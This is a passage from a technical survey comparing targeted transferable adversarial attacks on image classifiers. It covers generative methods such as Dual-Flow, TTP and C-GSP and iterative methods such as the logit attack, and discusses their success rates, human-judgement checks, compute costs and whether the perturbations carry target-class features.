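- The attacker clips this guess to the budget and gives it to the surrogate.
- The attacker updates the extra weights at once to lower the cross-entropy toward the target class, before moving on to the next step.

Clipped pixel values pass back no gradient, so the training relies on the changes that fit within the budget.

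Chen and colleagues argue that the updates build on one another, because the guesses at two neighbouring steps are nearly the same picture and an update that improves one should also improve the next. Their proof assumes sufficiently small steps, and it's unclear whether six steps over a quarter of the path are small enough. The ablation is better support. From ResNet-152, the full method averaged 70.8% over six victims. A version that added random noise to the photograph and trained on the path back from there reached at most 46.0%. One that trained at random noise levels, as in ordinary diffusion training, reached at most 33.0%, and its success fell quickly as the number of drawing steps grew, as one would expect if the network were receiving unfamiliar inputs. Adding a penalty that kept the output close to the original flow's lowered the full method's average to 56.1%.

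These are the multi-target results on the 1,000 competition pictures, averaged over eight target classes:

| Victim | C-GSP, from Inception-v3 | CGNC, from Inception-v3 | Dual-Flow, from Inception-v3 | C-GSP, from ResNet-152 | CGNC, from ResNet-152 | Dual-Flow, from ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate itself | 93.4% | 96.0% | 90.1% | 93.2% | 95.9% | 92.4% |
| Inception-v3 | – | – | – | 37.7% | 53.4% | 69.6% |
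| ResNet-152 | 41.6% | 42.5% | 77.1% | – | – | – |
| Inception-v4 | 66.9% | 59.4% | 77.2% | 47.6% | 51.5% | 71.9% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 66.6% | 48.1% | 66.8% | 45.1% | 34.2% | 56.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 46.4% | 63.0% | 82.6% | 64.2% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 40.0% | 51.3% | 73.0% | 41.7% | 62.2% | 73.7% |
| VGG-16 | 45.0% | 52.5% | 67.1% | 45.9% | 63.4% | 67.6% |

(C-GSP's figures for DenseNet-121 are really for DenseNet-201.)

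Dual-Flow does worst of the three on the surrogate but best, or level with the best, on every victim. It gains most where transfer was weak. From Inception-v3 to ResNet-152, for example, it leads CGNC by 35 points, while the two are equal from ResNet-152 to DenseNet-121, where CGNC already transferred well. Dual-Flow's perturbations therefore seem to depend less on features specific to the surrogate.

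Dual-Flow's advantage over CGNC is larger on six networks that are harder to fool because they were trained on adversarial examples, stylised pictures or unusual augmentations. With Inception-v3 as the source network, Dual-Flow's average success rate on these six was 62.3%, against 28.6% for CGNC. With ResNet-152 as the source, the averages were 66.9% and 51.1%. Blurring the attacked pictures before classification also reduced Dual-Flow's success less. In attacks from Inception-v3 to DenseNet-121, Dual-Flow succeeded on 53.0% of blurred pictures and CGNC on 28.3%.

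Specialising the generator for each target class helps only a little. Fine-tuning a copy per class, with erased patches as in CGNC, raised the average targeted success rate from 74.0% to 76.8% with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and from 70.8% to 73.2% with ResNet-152. (The paper reports 76.1% instead of 73.2% because its average includes the surrogate.) CGNC gained far more from the same fine-tuning.

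Dual-Flow's short training suggests that much of its lead comes from the pretrained model. Chen and colleagues trained the generator for 50,000 steps of eight images each, so it saw at most 400,000 images. That is less than a third of a pass over ImageNet, while CGNC trained for ten passes. No ablation trained the same network from random weights, which would directly measure the pretrained model's contribution.

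### Whether the picture still shows its source class

Chen and colleagues also tested Dual-Flow's images before clipping them to the pixel budget, and unseen networks assigned the target class to 88% to 98% of them. They describe these unclipped images as very close in meaning to the target class, so the networks are mostly classifying them correctly, and the high rates are not evidence of a strong unrestricted attack. Only the rates after clipping, between 56% and 86%, measure an attack. Even then, faint target-class features remain visible, and Chen and colleagues assume that the budget preserves the source class rather than testing this with human judges.

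The same thing can happen gradually in NatADiff. When Collins and colleagues raised $\mu$, the weight of the mixed prompt, from 0 to 0.5 with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the average error rate on the eight other networks rose from 47% to 66%. Two standard measures of image quality also improved. The Inception Score, which is higher when a classifier is confident about each picture and the pictures vary, rose from 26.1 to 32.0. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a set of pictures is from a reference set in a network's feature space, fell from 67.7 to 61.7 against ordinary ImageNet photographs.

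The strongest setting scores best on all three metrics, but at high values of $\mu$, some images show both classes, and in others the target class has completely replaced the source class. If the prompt was "tiger" and the image shows only toilet paper, a victim that outputs "toilet paper" is correct, but its answer still counts as an error. It would also wrongly count toward a targeted success rate.

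Quality scores can't detect this, because they don't compare a picture with its intended class. A clean drawing of toilet paper scores well on either measure. Collins and colleagues chose $\mu = 0.2$ partly because they inspected pictures by hand and found neither problem at that setting. They also note the best value seems to vary between pairs of classes, so a single setting may be safe for a tiger and toilet paper but not for another pair. Their plots of ResNet-50's features place NatADiff's pictures between the two classes, but ResNet-50 was the surrogate, so the plots show how the attacked network represents the pictures and not what people see in them.

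With ViT-H as the surrogate and random targets, every victim model mislabelled between 66% and 74% of the images. However, the Inception Score fell to 15.3, and Collins and colleagues concede that visible artefacts inflated the mislabelling rates.

Asking people can be a better check, depending on what they are asked. Zhang and colleagues showed five annotators each attacked picture beside the original and asked whether both showed the same item. The researchers also used CLIP's image encoder to measure how similar the two pictures were.

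| Attack | Judged the same item (1 = always) | CLIP similarity (1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|
| NCF (recolours the photograph) | 0.19 | 0.87 |
| ACA | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| DiffAttack | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| One photograph | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Concept, cautious | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Concept, aggressive | 0.88 | 0.80 |

The recolouring attack gets the highest CLIP score, but the annotators rejected it most often. This is partly because they were told to answer "no" if a clear colour difference affected recognition. The CLIP score also drops when the background changes, and the concept attack changes the background on purpose. Neither a high CLIP similarity nor a somewhat lower one is therefore good evidence of whether the source class survived.

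The study also doesn't test whether the target object has appeared next to the source object. Annotators were told to answer "yes" if the second picture showed essentially the same item, even with additional accessories. A picture of a corgi beside a pizza would therefore pass, although "pizza" would be a reasonable answer from the victim model.

The pictures that fool a model also need to be the ones that pass the human check. On the surrogate, the cautious rule succeeded on 97.8% of pictures and scored 0.97 with the annotators, so at least about 94% must have done both. The victim results don't support a similar conclusion. Under the aggressive rule, 12% of the judgements were "no", while at most 2.8% of pictures transferred to any of the five ordinary victims, so all of the transferring pictures could be among the ones that no longer showed the object. The same is true of DiffAttack, whose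 pictures failed the check about a quarter of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that it had replaced a border collie's eyes with those of another dog and removed a chow chow's forelegs. Reporting transfer only for pictures that passed the check would show how many did both, and the study already collected the data to do so.

Zhang and colleagues argue that very high transfer is impossible unless the image takes on the target class's features, which would compromise the identity of the original object. In their results, the rule that preserved the object best transferred worst. Dual-Flow also fits the claim that transfer needs target-class features, since its perturbations come from a drawing of the target class. But the claim that these features would compromise the object's identity is too strong. Dual-Flow limits the change to each pixel value to 16 out of 255, and most victim models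 still output the target class for most images. Classifiers can apparently respond to features much fainter than those that would change a person's mind about what the image shows, assuming people still see the original object at ε = 16.

A convincing test of an unrestricted attack would ask people to name what each picture shows, without giving them the original or the two candidate classes. It would count a targeted success only if they named the source class and not the target. It would count pictures showing both classes separately, because neither label is clearly wrong. The test would need random targets from unrelated classes, since even a careful observer may not be able to tell two similar dog breeds apart. NatADiff's untargeted version has this weakness, because it picks the class whose name is most similar to the source's. None of the targeted transfer rates reported for the unrestricted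 attacks here meets this standard.

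## Generative and iterative attacks compared under equal conditions

Papers that introduce a perturbation generator usually report a large lead over iterative attacks, while papers that introduce an iterative attack tend to report that it matches or beats generators. Most of the disagreement comes from the test conditions. The papers run iterative attacks with different step counts, surrogates and perturbation budgets, and each of these can change the success rate by tens of percentage points.

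### The generators' own comparisons

Naseer and colleagues compared TTP with feature attacks on the ten classes that Inkawhich and colleagues had used for FDA. For each target class they attacked 450 photographs from the other nine classes at ε = 16. These are the targeted success rates:

| Attack | ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | VGG-19 → ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Attack | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
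| FDA+fd, one layer | 21.0% | 34.0% | 2.1% |
| FDA, several layers | 48.3% | 48.3% | 5.4% |
| CDA | 75.7% | 53.7% | 17.1% |
| TTP | 84.4% | 69.6% | 47.1% |

The FDA+fd figures match Inkawhich and colleagues' published averages, so they probably come from that paper, not from a rerun. It's unclear which version of multi-layer FDA the 48.3% refers to. The version with the output term reached 57.9% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 on random target classes, which should be harder than the ten used here.

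TTP and CDA both clearly beat FDA on these numbers, but FDA had only ten steps per picture. The output-layer attacks in the group's larger test were also weak. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the momentum attack reached 3.4%, the momentum attack with random resizing 15.5%, and Po+Trip, an attack with a loss designed for targeted transfer, 19.4%, compared with 81.6% for TTP.

Yang and colleagues compared C-GSP with a stronger baseline, the logit attack, which Zhao and colleagues had proposed as an alternative to generators that needs less compute. They ran the logit attack for its full 300 steps, so too few steps can't explain its lower success rates. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and each image's target drawn from all 1,000 classes, C-GSP reached success rates of 22.9% to 37.4% on six victim models, and the logit attack 0.4% to 4.7%. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and eight target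 classes, the logit attack reached 3.5% to 12.8%, still far below C-GSP's 37.7% to 64.2%.

### More steps and a simpler loss

For years, researchers usually ran iterative attacks for only a few steps. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that one of the top teams in the 2017 contest used ten steps to build targeted images on single networks, and that other networks almost never assigned those images the target class. Later work mostly stayed at 20 steps or fewer, which suits untargeted attacks because they converge quickly.

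Zhao and colleagues ran the same loop for 300 steps on the 1,000 competition pictures, using each picture's assigned target class. They added three known aids to transfer: random resizing and padding of the picture at each step, smoothing of the gradient with a small filter, and momentum. Only the random resizing made much difference by itself. They also replaced cross-entropy with the logit loss, which is simply the negative of the target class's raw score:

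$$L_{\text{logit}} = -z_t$$

| Surrogate → victim | Cross-entropy, 20 steps | Cross-entropy, 300 steps | Logit, 20 steps | Logit, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 26.9% | 42.6% | 29.3% | 72.5% |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 17.3% | 30.4% | 24.0% | 62.7% |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 13.1% | 19.4% | 17.2% | 43.7% |
| VGG-16 → DenseNet-121 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 3.6% | 13.2% |
| Inception-v3 → DenseNet-121 | 0.8% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 5.3% |

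When attacks transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the two losses perform almost equally after 20 steps, so stopping there would give little reason to prefer either. Stopping early can even reverse a ranking. With an ensemble of surrogates, Po+Trip beat cross-entropy after 20 steps (56.8% against 51.6%) but lost to it after 100 (84.4% against 87.7%).

Zhao and colleagues attribute the logit loss's advantage to saturation, the problem that a temperature of 5 eases in generator training. Cross-entropy's gradient shrinks as the target class's probability rises, while the slope of the logit loss with respect to the target logit is always −1. Saturation can't be the whole explanation, because the momentum loop divides every gradient by its own size, which compensates for the shrinking at least until the gradient becomes too small for the computer to represent. The gradient's direction may also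 matter, since cross-entropy pushes down the closest rival class and the logit loss doesn't.

Two results fit this explanation. The Carlini–Wagner loss, which also uses raw scores but pushes down a rival class as well, did consistently worse than the logit loss, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that suppressing other classes hurts transfer. Weng and colleagues also found that long runs with the logit loss raise the scores of other classes considerably, as expected when the loss doesn't hold them down. Neither result separates the effect of the gradient's direction from that of its size. Running cross-entropy with the gradient rescaled before any rounding could occur would separate them.

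### TTP against the logit attack at two budgets

Zhao and colleagues then compared the logit attack with TTP directly, on TTP's ten target classes. Both methods used either one ResNet-50 or four ResNets of different depths. These are the targeted success rates:

| Budget | Attack | DenseNet-121, one surrogate | VGG-16, one surrogate | DenseNet-121, four surrogates | VGG-16, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
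| ε = 16 | TTP | 79.6% | 78.6% | 92.9% | 89.6% |
| ε = 16 | Logit | 75.9% | 72.5% | 99.4% | 97.7% |
| ε = 8 | TTP | 37.5% | 46.7% | 63.2% | 66.2% |
| ε = 8 | Logit | 44.5% | 46.8% | 92.6% | 87.0% |

With a single surrogate and the usual budget, TTP now leads by 4 to 6 points, compared with its 62-point lead over the best iterative attack on DenseNet-121 in Naseer and colleagues' own test. With four surrogates, the logit attack wins at both budgets, by more than 20 points at ε = 8.

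Zhao and colleagues suspect that the generator depends more on producing a pattern that the surrogate recognises as the target class, which a smaller budget suppresses. That is plausible, but the training budget may also matter. An iterative attack optimises each image for the budget it is given, whereas a generator learns to use the budget it was trained with. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* later made a comparison at both budgets using the generators that Naseer and colleagues had released, which were presumably trained at ε = 16. Clipping their output to ε = 8 would leave patterns learned for twice that budget.

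Results for C-GSP give some support to this. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, its success on VGG-16 fell from 57.0% at ε = 16 to 10.2% at ε = 8, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. In Yang and colleagues' test from Inception-v3, it fell only from 61.9% to 36.1%, and the logit attack reached 2.1% at ε = 8. The surrogates differ, and Yang and colleagues may have trained a separate generator for each budget, so the results don't contradict each other. But they do mean it is too strong to conclude that generators fail at small budgets. Retraining TTP at ε = 8 would show how much of its drop is avoidable.

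### Feature distribution attacks against the longer run

Zhao and colleagues could compare FDA with their attack only when building images from random noise with no limit on the perturbation, because FDA's code wasn't available. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, FDA with four layers and the output term had reached 65.8%. With the same number of steps, cross-entropy reached 69.3% and the logit loss reached 84.1%.

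The cross-entropy result is surprising because the output-only attack that Inkawhich and colleagues used as their baseline reached just 10.1% in this test. Neither attack used momentum, so the difference must come mostly from random resizing and gradient smoothing, which Zhao and colleagues applied and the earlier baseline apparently lacked. FDA also lacked them. The test therefore shows how weak the old baseline was, but gives less evidence about whether matching intermediate features is useful.

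Within the normal budget, the figures have to come from separate papers. FDA's are for five layers with the output term and ten steps:

| Surrogate → victim | FDA, 10 steps | Logit, 20 steps | Logit, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 57.9% | 29.3% | 72.5% |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 43.5% | 24.0% | 62.7% |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 50.1% | 17.2% | 43.7% |
| DenseNet-121 → VGG-16 | 48.0% | 13.5% | 38.7% |

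The two groups attacked different photographs, so a gap of a few points means little. But FDA succeeds about two to three times as often as a logit attack with twice as many steps, and from DenseNet-121 it appears to do at least as well as a logit attack with thirty times as many. Zhao and colleagues' test from noise used only ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and the longer logit attack does best from that model. Their conclusion that simple attacks outperform FDA may not hold for DenseNet-121. The obvious next experiment is to give FDA 300 steps and random resizing.

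### Fine-tuning and attacking every region

Two later methods from one research group improved the iterative attack further. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* takes a finished adversarial picture and adjusts it for ten more steps at an intermediate layer $k$, by maximising

$$\sum \big(\bar\Delta_t - \beta\,\bar\Delta_o\big) \odot f_k(x')$$

$\bar\Delta_t$ measures how strongly each feature raises the target class's score, and $\bar\Delta_o$ measures the same for the original class. The attacker averages both over copies of the picture with random patches masked out, so they depend less on any one region. With β = 0.2, the attack mostly strengthens window-screen features and, to a lesser degree, weakens viaduct features. For ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, it uses the last layer in the third group of blocks, close to where FDA worked best. Unlike FDA, it needs no auxiliary classifier.

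The method's new step is to finish by taking a weighted average of the images produced during fine-tuning, with each image counting 0.8 times as much as the next. The group found that fine-tuning tends to circle around the edge of a flat region of the loss surface, and averaging brings the result closer to the middle. For the logit attack with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, fine-tuning with averaging raised success on DenseNet-121 from 70.0% to 78.6%, and on Inception-v3 from 9.1% to 18.7%.

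Networks rely on different parts of a picture to recognise the target class, so an attack may place the target's features in a part the victim doesn't rely on. *Everywhere Attack* addresses this by spreading the attack across the picture. At each step the attacker divides the picture into 16 blocks, picks nine at random, and makes a separate picture from each by filling the rest with a uniform colour. The attacker then pushes all nine pictures, together with the full one, toward the target class. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and cross-entropy as the loss, the region VGG-16 relied on covered 38% of the region ResNet-50 relied on. The block-wise version raised this to 65%.

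Both papers compared their attacks with TTP and C-GSP on the same ten classes, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ε = 16:

| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, fine-tuned and averaged | 78.8% | 75.2% | 23.2% | – |
| Logit, every region | 83.1% | 74.0% | 22.8% | 35.8% |
| Clean Feature Mixup, every region | 93.7% | 90.0% | 59.0% | 59.3% |
| TTP | 79.5% | 75.4% | 39.8% | 44.6% |
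| C-GSP | 67.5% | 57.0% | 30.1% | 34.4% |

The two papers report identical TTP figures for the three victim models they share, so these count as one measurement. The tuned logit attack ties with TTP on DenseNet-121 and VGG-16 but does clearly worse on Inception-v3. At ε = 8, it leads on DenseNet-121 (44.8% against 38.6%) and ties on VGG-16, but TTP still leads on Inception-v3 (5.7% against 2.7%). Whether the two families are equal on average therefore depends on which victims are included.

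Clean Feature Mixup combined with the block-wise method beats TTP on all four victims, by 14 to 19 points. That is the strongest result for iterative attacks in a direct comparison, but TTP and C-GSP both date from 2021. The cross-entropy generators that Weng and colleagues trained at a temperature of 5 reached 90.6% on DenseNet-121, about 3 points behind the iterative attack. M3D averaged 93.6% over four unseen convolutional networks. Against these generators, the iterative attack would probably have little or no advantage on convolutional victims.

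Iterative attacks may have caught up partly because they now create many varied inputs from one picture. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks*, found that the techniques Zhao and colleagues had used produced perturbations that also worked better when added to other pictures. They then optimised each perturbation on random crops as well as on the whole image. A generator gets this variety from its training photographs, while iterative attacks can get some of it without training by using resized copies, crops, blocks and other pictures' features.

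### Surrogate, target classes and training data

The choice of surrogate affects iterative attacks more than generative ones. When the surrogate changes from ResNet-50 to a VGG network (VGG-16 in one test, VGG-19 in the other), the logit attack's success on DenseNet-121 falls from 72.5% to 13.2%, while TTP's falls from 81.6% to 45.8%. The direct comparisons that favour iterative attacks all use ResNet surrogates, and the one that most favours C-GSP uses Inception-v3. This difference in surrogates explains much of the disagreement between the comparisons, though it may not be deliberate, since the released TTP generators were trained on ResNet-50.

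Newer iterative attacks have narrowed the gap with generative attacks, even when the surrogate is Inception-v3. With that surrogate and random targets, Clean Feature Mixup combined with the block-wise method reaches a 25.6% success rate on VGG-16, close to the 26.6% of C-GSP's twenty generators. The iterative attack reaches 29.8% on ResNet-50 and 40.3% on DenseNet-121, while C-GSP reaches 25.0% on the larger ResNet-152 and 26.8% on the larger DenseNet-201. These figures come from different papers, and the copies of Inception-v3 may differ. Dual-Flow does far better from Inception-v3, averaging 74.0% over six victim models, but only for eight target classes.

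An iterative attacker can also switch surrogates immediately, while a generator would have to be retrained from scratch. In *Everywhere Attack*, replacing ResNet-50 with a copy that had undergone very light adversarial training raised the plain logit attack's average over four victims from 38.6% to 46.0%.

Nearly all these comparisons use ten target classes, because testing random targets with TTP would take a thousand generators for each surrogate. The ten classes are somewhat easy. The six iterative attacks in *Everywhere Attack* lost between 3 and 6 points on average when tested on random classes instead of these ten, and on DenseNet-121 TTP lost 4 when Naseer and colleagues went from ten classes to a hundred. The drop is similar for both families, so it shouldn't affect the comparison much.

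How unlikely the target is for each image matters more. Zhao and colleagues targeted classes at different ranks in the network's original predictions. For the second-ranked class, cross-entropy succeeded 89.9% of the time and the logit loss 83.8%. For the lowest-ranked of the 1,000 classes, the logit loss succeeded 52.8% of the time and cross-entropy 25.1%. Testing only plausible targets would therefore have favored cross-entropy, even though it is much weaker on unlikely ones. On the least likely classes, even the block-wise Clean Feature Mixup dropped from 69.8% to 59.1%, averaged over the four victim networks. The papers don't give results for generators on targets chosen this way.

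Papers on generators also still compare against weak baselines. *AIM*, which trained targeted generators for three classes, included PGD, a plain iterative attack, among its baselines.

The generators' extra training data is harder to equalise, since an iterative attack doesn't use any. Both kinds of attack rely on a surrogate trained on the victim's dataset, but a generator also needs many images for its own training, and their kind and number matter. Yang and colleagues trained C-GSP on ImageNet, on everyday photographs from MS-COCO and on comics, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate each time. Success rates on DenseNet-201 were 79.9%, 70.3% and 60.4%, respectively. The three sets contain about 1.2 million, 82,000 and 50,000 images, so the test can't separate the effect of an unfamiliar kind of image from that of a smaller training set.

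Attacks on commercial services test transfer when the attacker doesn't know the victim's training data. Google Cloud Vision returns up to ten labels for a picture. When Zhao and colleagues built adversarial pictures on four diverse networks, the logit attack got the target label into that list for 18 of 100. In *Everywhere Attack*, which used one lightly adversarially trained ResNet-50, the logit attack succeeded on 6 and the block-wise Clean Feature Mixup on 47. Neither test included a generator. M3D, which is a generator, reached 24% and 61% on the same service, but these results were for two chosen classes, so they don't show whether generative or iterative attacks work better there.

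### What one picture and a million pictures cost

Yang and colleagues timed the logit attack at about 3.9 seconds per picture with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, or 13 milliseconds for each of its 300 steps. One pass through their generator took about 15 milliseconds. Zhao and colleagues timed the logit attack at about three seconds per picture on a Tesla P100 graphics card.

Training is what makes a generator expensive. A backward pass costs roughly twice as much as a forward pass, so a training step takes about 45 milliseconds per picture in the generator and 13 in the surrogate, or 58 in all. TTP trains on two million pictures per class, counting the augmented copies:

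$$2{,}000{,}000 \times 0.058\ \text{s} = 116{,}000\ \text{s} \approx 32\ \text{hours}$$

The logit attack could perturb about 30,000 pictures in that time, so TTP saves time only for an attacker who wants more pictures than that with the same target label. FDA's five auxiliary classifiers need about 2.6 million forward passes through the surrogate, or roughly three hours, and each picture then takes ten steps. FDA therefore starts to save time much sooner, at about 3,000 pictures per class.

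The table extends this to other methods on a single graphics card. The figures for the shared generators are calculated assuming five CGNC networks of 200 classes each, which train on 128 million pictures in total and run as fast as C-GSP's. The table omits the small amount of computation needed to fit FDA's classifiers to the stored features.

| Method | One picture | A million pictures, one target class | A million pictures, any of 1,000 classes |
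|---|---|---|---|
| Logit attack, 300 steps | 4 seconds | 45 days | 45 days |
| Every region, 200 steps | 26 seconds | 300 days | 300 days |
| FDA, five layers and output | 3 hours | 1.6 days | 130 days |
| TTP | 32 hours | 1.5 days | 3.7 years |
| Shared generators (CGNC) | 17 days | 17 days | 86 days |

These estimates are rough, and real timings could easily differ by a factor of two or three. Newer hardware would shorten every time in the table, and larger batches would help some methods more than others. The ordering in the first two columns is probably correct. For a single picture, an iterative attack is fastest unless someone has already released a suitable generator, which would take 15 milliseconds. For a million pictures with one label, training a model in advance saves weeks.

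The comparison is closer in the last column. An attacker who wants to be able to target any label would need to perturb about two million pictures before the shared generators took less computing time than the logit attack. Computing time would be their only advantage, since CGNC succeeds less often with 200 classes per generator than with eight. The block-wise attack processes ten pictures at every step, so it takes nearly seven times as much computing time per picture as the logit attack. In the direct comparison with TTP, the only iterative attack that won on every victim model was a block-wise one, and perturbing a million pictures that way would take most of a year.

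## Whether the perturbations carry a pattern of the target class that many networks recognise

A targeted success rate shows how often a victim model assigns the attacker's label, but not why. The perturbation might contain a pattern that networks in general recognise as the target class, such as a window screen, or it might only push one particular photograph across a decision boundary. Yang and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities by testing the perturbation without the photograph.

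### The perturbation without the photograph

They gave 1,000 ImageNet photographs to a C-GSP generator that had Inception-v3 as its surrogate, kept only the perturbations, and stretched each one to the full pixel range:

$$v = 255 \cdot \frac{\delta + 16}{32}$$

Pixel values that the generator left unchanged become mid-grey, and every change becomes about eight times larger, so the pattern appears at full contrast on a grey background. Other networks gave these pictures a mean confidence in the target class of 0.46 (DenseNet-201), 0.44 (Inception-v4) and 0.35 (ResNet-152). Guessing among 1,000 classes would give about 0.001, and perturbations from the momentum attack scored below 0.01.

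The momentum attack is a weak baseline. Its perturbations, when made on Inception-v3, move at most 1% of pictures into the target class on any ordinary victim network, so there was little reason to expect them to carry a recognisable pattern. An iterative attack that does transfer, such as the logit attack run for 300 steps on ResNet-50, would have been a fairer comparison.

Chen and colleagues later ran the same kind of test on Dual-Flow and CGNC. The table compares how often six unseen convolutional networks output the target class for the attacked photographs and for the stretched perturbations alone:

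| Generator | Surrogate | Perturbation on a photograph | Perturbation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGNC | Inception-v3 | 52.8% | 13.8% |
| CGNC | ResNet-152 | 58.4% | 30.4% |
| Dual-Flow | Inception-v3 | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| Dual-Flow | ResNet-152 | 70.8% | 73.1% |

Dual-Flow's perturbations work about as well without the photograph as with it. Against some victim networks they work better alone, presumably because the photograph's content interferes with the pattern. For example, when transferred from ResNet-152 to Inception-ResNet-v2, they succeed 78.3% of the time without the photograph and 56.1% with it.

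CGNC's perturbations lose most of their effect when shown without the photographs. In transfer from Inception-v3 to VGG-16, CGNC succeeds on 52.5% of attacked photographs, but VGG-16 recognises the target class in only 3.4% of the perturbations shown alone. A perturbation can therefore transfer well without being recognisable by itself. One likely reason is that the generator fits each perturbation to its photograph, for instance by altering existing edges. The test also magnifies a faint pattern eightfold on a grey background, and a network may fail to recognise the result simply because it is an unusual image. So a high score in this test is good evidence that the perturbation contains class features, but a low score is weak evidence that it doesn't.

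Chen and colleagues also compared the perturbations by eye. CGNC's are mostly small, repeated motifs, while Dual-Flow's look more like a whole object of the target class.

### When the perturbation outweighs the photograph

The idea of studying the photograph and the perturbation as two separate inputs is older. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, asked which of the two determines the network's output. (This is a different group from the one that proposed the concept-based attack.) They treat all 1,000 logits as one vector. If $L_a$ is the vector for input $a$, $L_b$ the vector for input $b$, and $L_c$ the vector for their sum $c = a + b$, they compute the Pearson correlation

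$$r(L_a, L_c) = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(L_a, L_c)}{\sigma_{L_a}\,\sigma_{L_c}}$$

and the same for $b$. Whichever input has the higher correlation with the sum contributed more to the output.

They first checked the measure on 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs added together. In 445 pairs, VGG-19 gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and in 96% of those it was the photograph with the higher correlation. When they added moderate random noise to a photograph, the photograph's correlation with the result was still 0.91.

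Zhang and colleagues then built a universal perturbation, one fixed pattern for every picture, toward the class "sea lion" at ε = 10. The logits of the attacked picture followed those of the perturbation and had almost no correlation with those of the original photograph, which acted much like the random noise in the earlier test. With an ordinary iterative attack, the output correlated strongly with the photograph and weakly with the perturbation, even though the label had changed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that perturbations made for one picture form features of the target class only in combination with that picture. Their main analysis uses a single photograph and a single target class, which is weak support for a general rule, although they include further examples in a supplement.

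Yang and colleagues repeated the correlation test with C-GSP. They report that its perturbations behave like the universal ones, while the momentum attack's perturbations behave like noise.

It would be natural to think that a perturbation strong enough to drown out the photograph must also transfer. Zhang and colleagues' own transfer results show otherwise:

| Surrogate | On the surrogate | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet |
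|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 82.9% | – | 13.7% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| VGG-19 | 75.6% | 44.5% | – | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| ResNet-152 | 70.2% | 1.6% | 1.1% | – | 0.07% |
| GoogLeNet | 62.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% | – |

The "sea lion" pattern that dominates VGG-16 has almost no effect on ResNet-152. Class features in a perturbation can evidently be specific to one network or, at most, to it and its close relatives.

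At the same budget and for the same class, a single-class version of C-GSP did much better in one direction. Trained on ResNet-152, it reached 29.8% on VGG-16 and 24.8% on VGG-19, but trained on VGG-16, it reached only 0.14% on ResNet-152. The generator had learned a pattern from ResNet-152 that the VGGs partly recognised, while what it learned from VGG-16 almost never transferred to ResNet-152.

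Zhang and colleagues also give a correlation for each pair of networks, based on the "sea lion" perturbations. The values are highest between the two VGGs (0.48 and 0.55), where targeted transfer is also highest, but the relationship doesn't hold for the other pairs. The correlation is 0.36 both from ResNet-152 to VGG-16 and from VGG-16 to AlexNet, an older convolutional network, yet the success rates are 1.6% and 0.03%. A correlation computed on the perturbations themselves is also nearly a second measurement of transfer, so it can't explain transfer. Centred kernel alignment would be more informative because it compares two networks on ordinary photographs. If shared representations cause the transfer, pairs with higher alignment should have higher targeted success, even when the victim networks are equally accurate.

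### Where the pattern comes from

The C-GSP generators that Yang and colleagues trained on MS-COCO or comics succeeded less often than the one trained on ImageNet, but in their examples all three draw similar patterns for the same target class. Even the one trained only on comics could add a recognisable viaduct to a photograph. Zhang and colleagues found even less dependence on the training images. Against GoogLeNet, their universal perturbations averaged 59.9% over eight classes when trained on ImageNet, 59.8% on MS-COCO and 60.0% on Places365, a collection of scenes.

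The training pictures do need some content, though. Zhang and colleagues got worse results with plain white pictures and with random noise, and Yang and colleagues found that a generator trained on noise performed badly even on the surrogate model it was trained against. The perturbation apparently has to be trained to stay effective when added to realistic images, whatever they show.

However, all of these generators used the same surrogate, which had learned its classes from ImageNet. The similar patterns therefore show that the class information comes from the surrogate and not from the images the generators perturb, but they don't show that a different surrogate would lead to the same pattern.

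Naseer and colleagues give an example where the pattern differed between networks. They trained TTP generators for the class "snowmobile" with DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-169 as surrogates. Before clipping, the generator trained with DenseNet-121 emphasised the vehicle's blades, while the one trained with DenseNet-169 emphasised pine trees in the background. The two networks belong to one family and were trained on the same photographs, yet they seem to recognise the class by different evidence. This is a judgement by eye about one class, but it fits the benefit of training against several networks of one family, since each can contribute cues that the others don't use. For targeted transfer to VGG-16, replacing a single ResNet-50 with four ResNets raised success from 56.7% to 85.1% for "grey owl" and from 70.4% to 89.6% for "snowmobile". It made almost no difference for "French bulldog" (63.7%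 against 63.3%).

Pine trees aren't part of a snowmobile, so a network can learn to associate them with the class only because they often appear in the same photographs. Another network would need to be trained on similar photographs to respond to them.

### Victims with the surrogate's architecture and a different training

Naseer and colleagues attacked several versions of ResNet-50, which was also their surrogate, so architecture can't explain the differences between the rows below. The AugMix training method shows the network heavily altered versions of each photograph. The adversarially trained networks learned from different perturbations, limited in either l-infinity size or Euclidean length (l2).

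| How the victim was trained | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | TTP, ε = 16 | TTP, ε = 32 | TTP from four ResNets, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with AugMix | 77.5% | 73.1% | 78.7% | 88.8% |
| Photographs and stylised pictures | 74.6% | 87.4% | 91.3% | 93.0% |
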